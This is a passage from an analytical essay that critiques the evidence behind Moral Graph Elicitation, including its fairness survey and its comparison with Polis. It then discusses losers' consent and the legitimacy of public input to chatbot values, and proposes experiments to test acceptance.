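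The institute acknowledges that none of the participants in the moral graph trial had used a model trained on the result, and it expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. For example, a father might give his own card the highest rating, then change his mind when the chatbot follows someone else's card in a conversation with his daughter.

### Whether a lower-ranked value was in a fair place

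Another question addresses the problem of people whose values lose more directly. The team showed participants their own value with two neighbours from the final graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. When asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89 per cent said it had. This is the most useful result in the survey, because everyone who saw two such neighbours had lost at least one comparison.

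Every participant who saw where their value ranked saw it placed above one value as well as below another, and people more easily accept another value ranking higher when their own also ranks above something. The team could have tested this effect by showing half the participants only the value ranked wiser than theirs. If 89 per cent of that half had still called the position fair, the lower-ranked value would have made no difference.

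The paper's appendix makes a stronger claim. It says the team asked people with a less wise value whether they endorsed the winning value over their own, and that in 89 per cent of cases they did. It cites the paper's description of the fairness question as evidence, so this seems to be the same result in stronger words. The fairness question doesn't support that wording, for two reasons.

People can think a result is fair without preferring it. A candidate who loses an election after an honest count usually accepts the result but still thinks she would have done the job better. The team defines endorsing a wiser value as no longer needing the old one, which goes much further than calling a position fair.

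The wiser value that a participant sees may also not be the one that wins. Suppose four values form a chain and a participant's value is second from the bottom. She sees the value directly above hers, but not the one at the top. She may think the next value is a small improvement on hers and the top one is a serious mistake.

Klingefjord and colleagues also use the stronger reading to support their hope that humans could check a superintelligent system's additions to a moral graph. If participants agreed only that their value was in a fair position, they may have been judging the procedure, and we learn little about whether they could check a more intelligent system's moral reasoning.

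A high average could also hide widespread objection in a small group. If all 500 participants answered, about 55 didn't call their value's position fair. In principle, all 55 could have been among the 60 participants who had mentioned having or considering an abortion, though this is very unlikely. It is more plausible that, say, 20 out of 30 strictly religious participants objected, which would lower the overall figure by only four points. The institute has published data on participants' experience of the process, but finding out whether the losers accepted the result would require looking at the answers separately for each question, religion and position in the graph.

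It would also help to know how many people answered, which the team's account of the question doesn't give. Participants couldn't see the final graph until the others had finished voting, so the team presumably contacted them again later. Suppose that 400 of 500 participants replied and 356 of them called the position fair. If only half of the other 100 would have agreed, the true figure would be about 81 per cent rather than 89, which would still be a good result.

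### The comparison with Polis

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two exercises on Polis, the tool that groups people by how they vote on short statements, each with a sample of 300 people representative of the United States. The team modelled both on Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input to AI. In that project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the ones with broad support. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. These tests measured the model's behaviour, so they don't show whether people who had voted for other principles accepted it.

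One of the two Polis exercises asked people to help pick rules for a chatbot, as Anthropic had, and began with 25 statements from Anthropic's original project. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl considering an abortion. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on all the relevant questions. Its participants were more likely to say that their contributions captured what they cared about, and more likely to trust the process. With groups of 500 and 300, and about three quarters of people agreeing, a gap of more than six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

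Even a large gap in ratings might have little to do with the moral graph. Its participants had a personal conversation with a chatbot about what mattered to them, and in the interview that the team printed, the chatbot thanked the woman six times and called her input invaluable. Polis participants are not asked for a personal story. People who have just had that much attention may give higher ratings to whatever comes next, including a simple vote.

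Participants in the trial could also choose which of the three questions to answer, while neither group of Polis participants could. Someone who dislikes talking about abortion could pick the homework question in the trial, but had to consider abortion or leave in the second Polis exercise. The fairest comparison would therefore use only the trial participants who picked the abortion question, although they still chose their topic and the Polis participants did not.

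The two groups also read different things. The team started the second Polis exercise with the first 25 opening answers from the trial's interviews about abortion, which were the kind of first reactions that the interviewing chatbot was designed to get past. The trial's own participants read values cards instead. A trial participant who reads a courteous card about helping the girl find wise mentors would very likely gain more respect for other people than a Polis participant who reads that she should just follow the Bible.

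Turning slogans into readable values is part of the team's method, so the team could fairly claim the advantage this brings if the aim is to choose between two complete processes. But the advantage would then be evidence for the interview and the cards, while the claim about expert values depends on the stories and the ranking. People might like the interview just as much if the organisers ranked the cards by counting votes.

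Researchers could find out by giving everyone the same interview and randomly assigning them to one of three groups. The first group would read transition stories and build a moral graph, the second would vote on the cards in Polis, and the third would choose favourite cards. All three tasks would take the same time, and a team with no stake in any of the methods would run the study.

Each group would also answer the fairness question. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their 89 per cent reflects a kind of legitimacy that direct voting can't achieve, because in a vote only the winning votes contribute to the result. But they didn't ask the Polis participants whether their statements were fairly placed. Someone who has written a statement can judge this by comparing it with one that scored higher and one that scored lower, and perhaps 89 per cent of Polis participants would say yes too.

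### People who took no part

A survey of participants can't show what outsiders would think of the process. If a company trained a popular chatbot on a moral graph, nearly all the people affected would be outsiders who had never been interviewed or read a story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask whether an appropriate group had taken part, and that they don't know how well the process would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

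Suitable questions already exist. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) measured input legitimacy by asking people whether all citizens had been able to take part in a decision, whether "people like me" could voice their opinions, and whether people like them could influence the process. A Nigerian user of a chatbot trained on the 2023 graph would have to answer no to the first question, and probably to the others. An American who wasn't in the sample might still say people like her had a voice, if she knew the sample matched the population.

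In *It's Not Just the Taking Part That Counts* (2020), Pow, van Dijk and Marien argue that people outside a mini-public connect with it by seeing its members as people like themselves. A moral graph makes this difficult because its cards are anonymous. A Christian user can't tell whether any Christians preferred the value that beat hers. Without naming anyone, the organisers could tell her how many religious participants supported each edge.

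People may also trust appointed experts more than critics of expert panels expect. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) describes an experiment in which American Facebook users saw decisions about online posts, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, which weakens the case for avoiding named experts in order to win public trust. However, a panel that applies a website's rules has a narrower task than one that decides what to tell a girl considering an abortion, and people would probably argue much more about who should sit on the latter.

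In the same experiment, people's agreement with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than the identity of the decision-maker did. The researchers measured legitimacy through five ratings, including satisfaction with the outcome, trust in the process, and fairness and impartiality. These ratings were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha was 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two), so people who liked an outcome also tended to call the process fair. Some of the 89 per cent who thought their value was in a fair position may likewise have said so because they liked the value above it.

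In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its existing Model Spec, its written guidelines for them. People mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of it in response to the disagreements. The comparison shows how closely rules written by a company's staff match public opinion. It shows less about whether people would accept rules they disagree with. To learn that, OpenAI would have to ask the people who disagreed whether they could live with the rules that remained.

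The Collective Intelligence Project could put such questions to people in many countries. According to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026), it has held seven rounds of deliberation with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and every other month it questions a sample meant to represent the world's population. Trusting AI in general is different from accepting a particular ranking of values. To test acceptance, the project could show people part of a moral graph they had no role in building, explain how the values were ranked, and ask those who preferred a lower-ranked value whether they would accept a chatbot that followed the winning one.

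### Accepting a decision after losing

Political scientists call it losers' consent when people who didn't get the outcome they wanted still accept it as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing about other people's experiences increases this consent. They recruited 181 people through Prolific and randomly varied whether each participant had an interview with an AI system and whether she used an interactive display of other people's views.

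The voice interviews lasted 45 minutes. The interviewer asked about the participant's life and then about the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether companies should prefer local workers to foreign ones. A language model read the transcripts and estimated how strongly each person would support a given proposal, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. It also estimated how relevant the person's experience was to the proposal.

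The display showed each interviewee as a small figure on a chart. Interviewees further to the right were predicted to support the proposal more, and those higher up had more relevant experience. After voting on the proposal, the participant had to look at three people with different views and highly relevant experience. She could listen to each in their own voice, and she was asked how connected she felt to them and how she thought they would vote. A final page showed the majority's decision with a brief justification.

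All the participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Even so, the display increased trust, understanding of other people's perspectives and the perceived legitimacy of the decisions. Participants who used it also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect. The display didn't consistently make people more curious about one another or more willing to engage, because seeing opposed views sometimes drew attention to their divisions.

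This experiment gives better evidence than the moral graph survey about how people react to losing a decision. Random assignment separates the effect of the display from that of the interview, so personal attention from a chatbot can't explain the display's results. Participants also responded to decisions they had opposed, while the moral graph trial asked people about a position between two neighbours. However, the experiment was small, with about 45 people in each of its four groups, and its designers ran it themselves. The outcome also didn't affect anyone's wages.

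Fulay and colleagues argue that people's acceptance of a decision depends less on the outcome alone than on whether they think the procedure is fair. The content moderation experiment seems to contradict this, since agreement with the outcome mattered more. Both could be right, because the Facebook users learned only what kind of body had made a decision, while Fulay and colleagues' participants spent time with the people behind the votes. A short label may do little to help people accept a decision they opposed, compared with a recording of someone explaining how she lives on the minimum wage. If so, telling users that a chatbot follows "the public's wisest values" won't achieve much.

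The result also gives some support to Klingefjord and colleagues' suggestion to replace GPT-4's invented stories with real ones from interviews. Real accounts might make a ranking more acceptable even if they changed none of the votes, but participants would give up some privacy. Many people would talk about their wages under a false name but wouldn't let strangers hear them describe an abortion.

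### When the values of experienced people win

In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, participants could see whose experience was most relevant to a proposal, but the decision page presented the result as a majority vote. In the moral graph trial, participants judged the position of their value without learning whether the person who wrote a wiser value had ever faced the situation. So neither study tested whether people accept a result because experienced people's values prevailed.

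The result of such a test isn't obvious. If someone who opposes abortion learned that the idea of beginning a reply with the girl's fears came from a woman who had once been as frightened, she might accept the reply more readily. She might also suspect that the organisers had listened only to women who were glad they had abortions, and then she would trust the result less than if they had told her nothing about the author.

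An experiment could settle this with people who took no part in building the graph. Each would read two replies to the girl and choose the better one. The researchers would then tell her that the company will use the other reply, and give one of four reasons at random:

- Most people preferred it.
- A panel of psychologists and clergy recommended it.
- Other participants judged the value behind it wiser.
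- Other participants judged the value behind it wiser, and it came from a woman who had faced the same decision.

The last two reasons differ only in the author's experience, so comparing them would show what that information adds. The researchers would ask separately whether the participant agrees with the decision and whether she accepts it. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* includes both statements in its questionnaire but combines them into one measure of how favourably people see a decision. Studying losers' consent requires separate measures, because it concerns people who accept a decision they disagree with.

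To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 60 per cent, the researchers would need about 390 people for each reason, or 1,560 altogether. To avoid lying to participants, they could use only pairs of replies in which the one the company adopts really won the vote, the panel's recommendation and the comparison of values, and its value really came from a woman with the experience. This rules out many pairs, including those in which experienced people and the majority disagree. For those, the researchers could run a separate comparison that leaves out the majority's preference, and ask the same people again after they had used the chatbot for a month.
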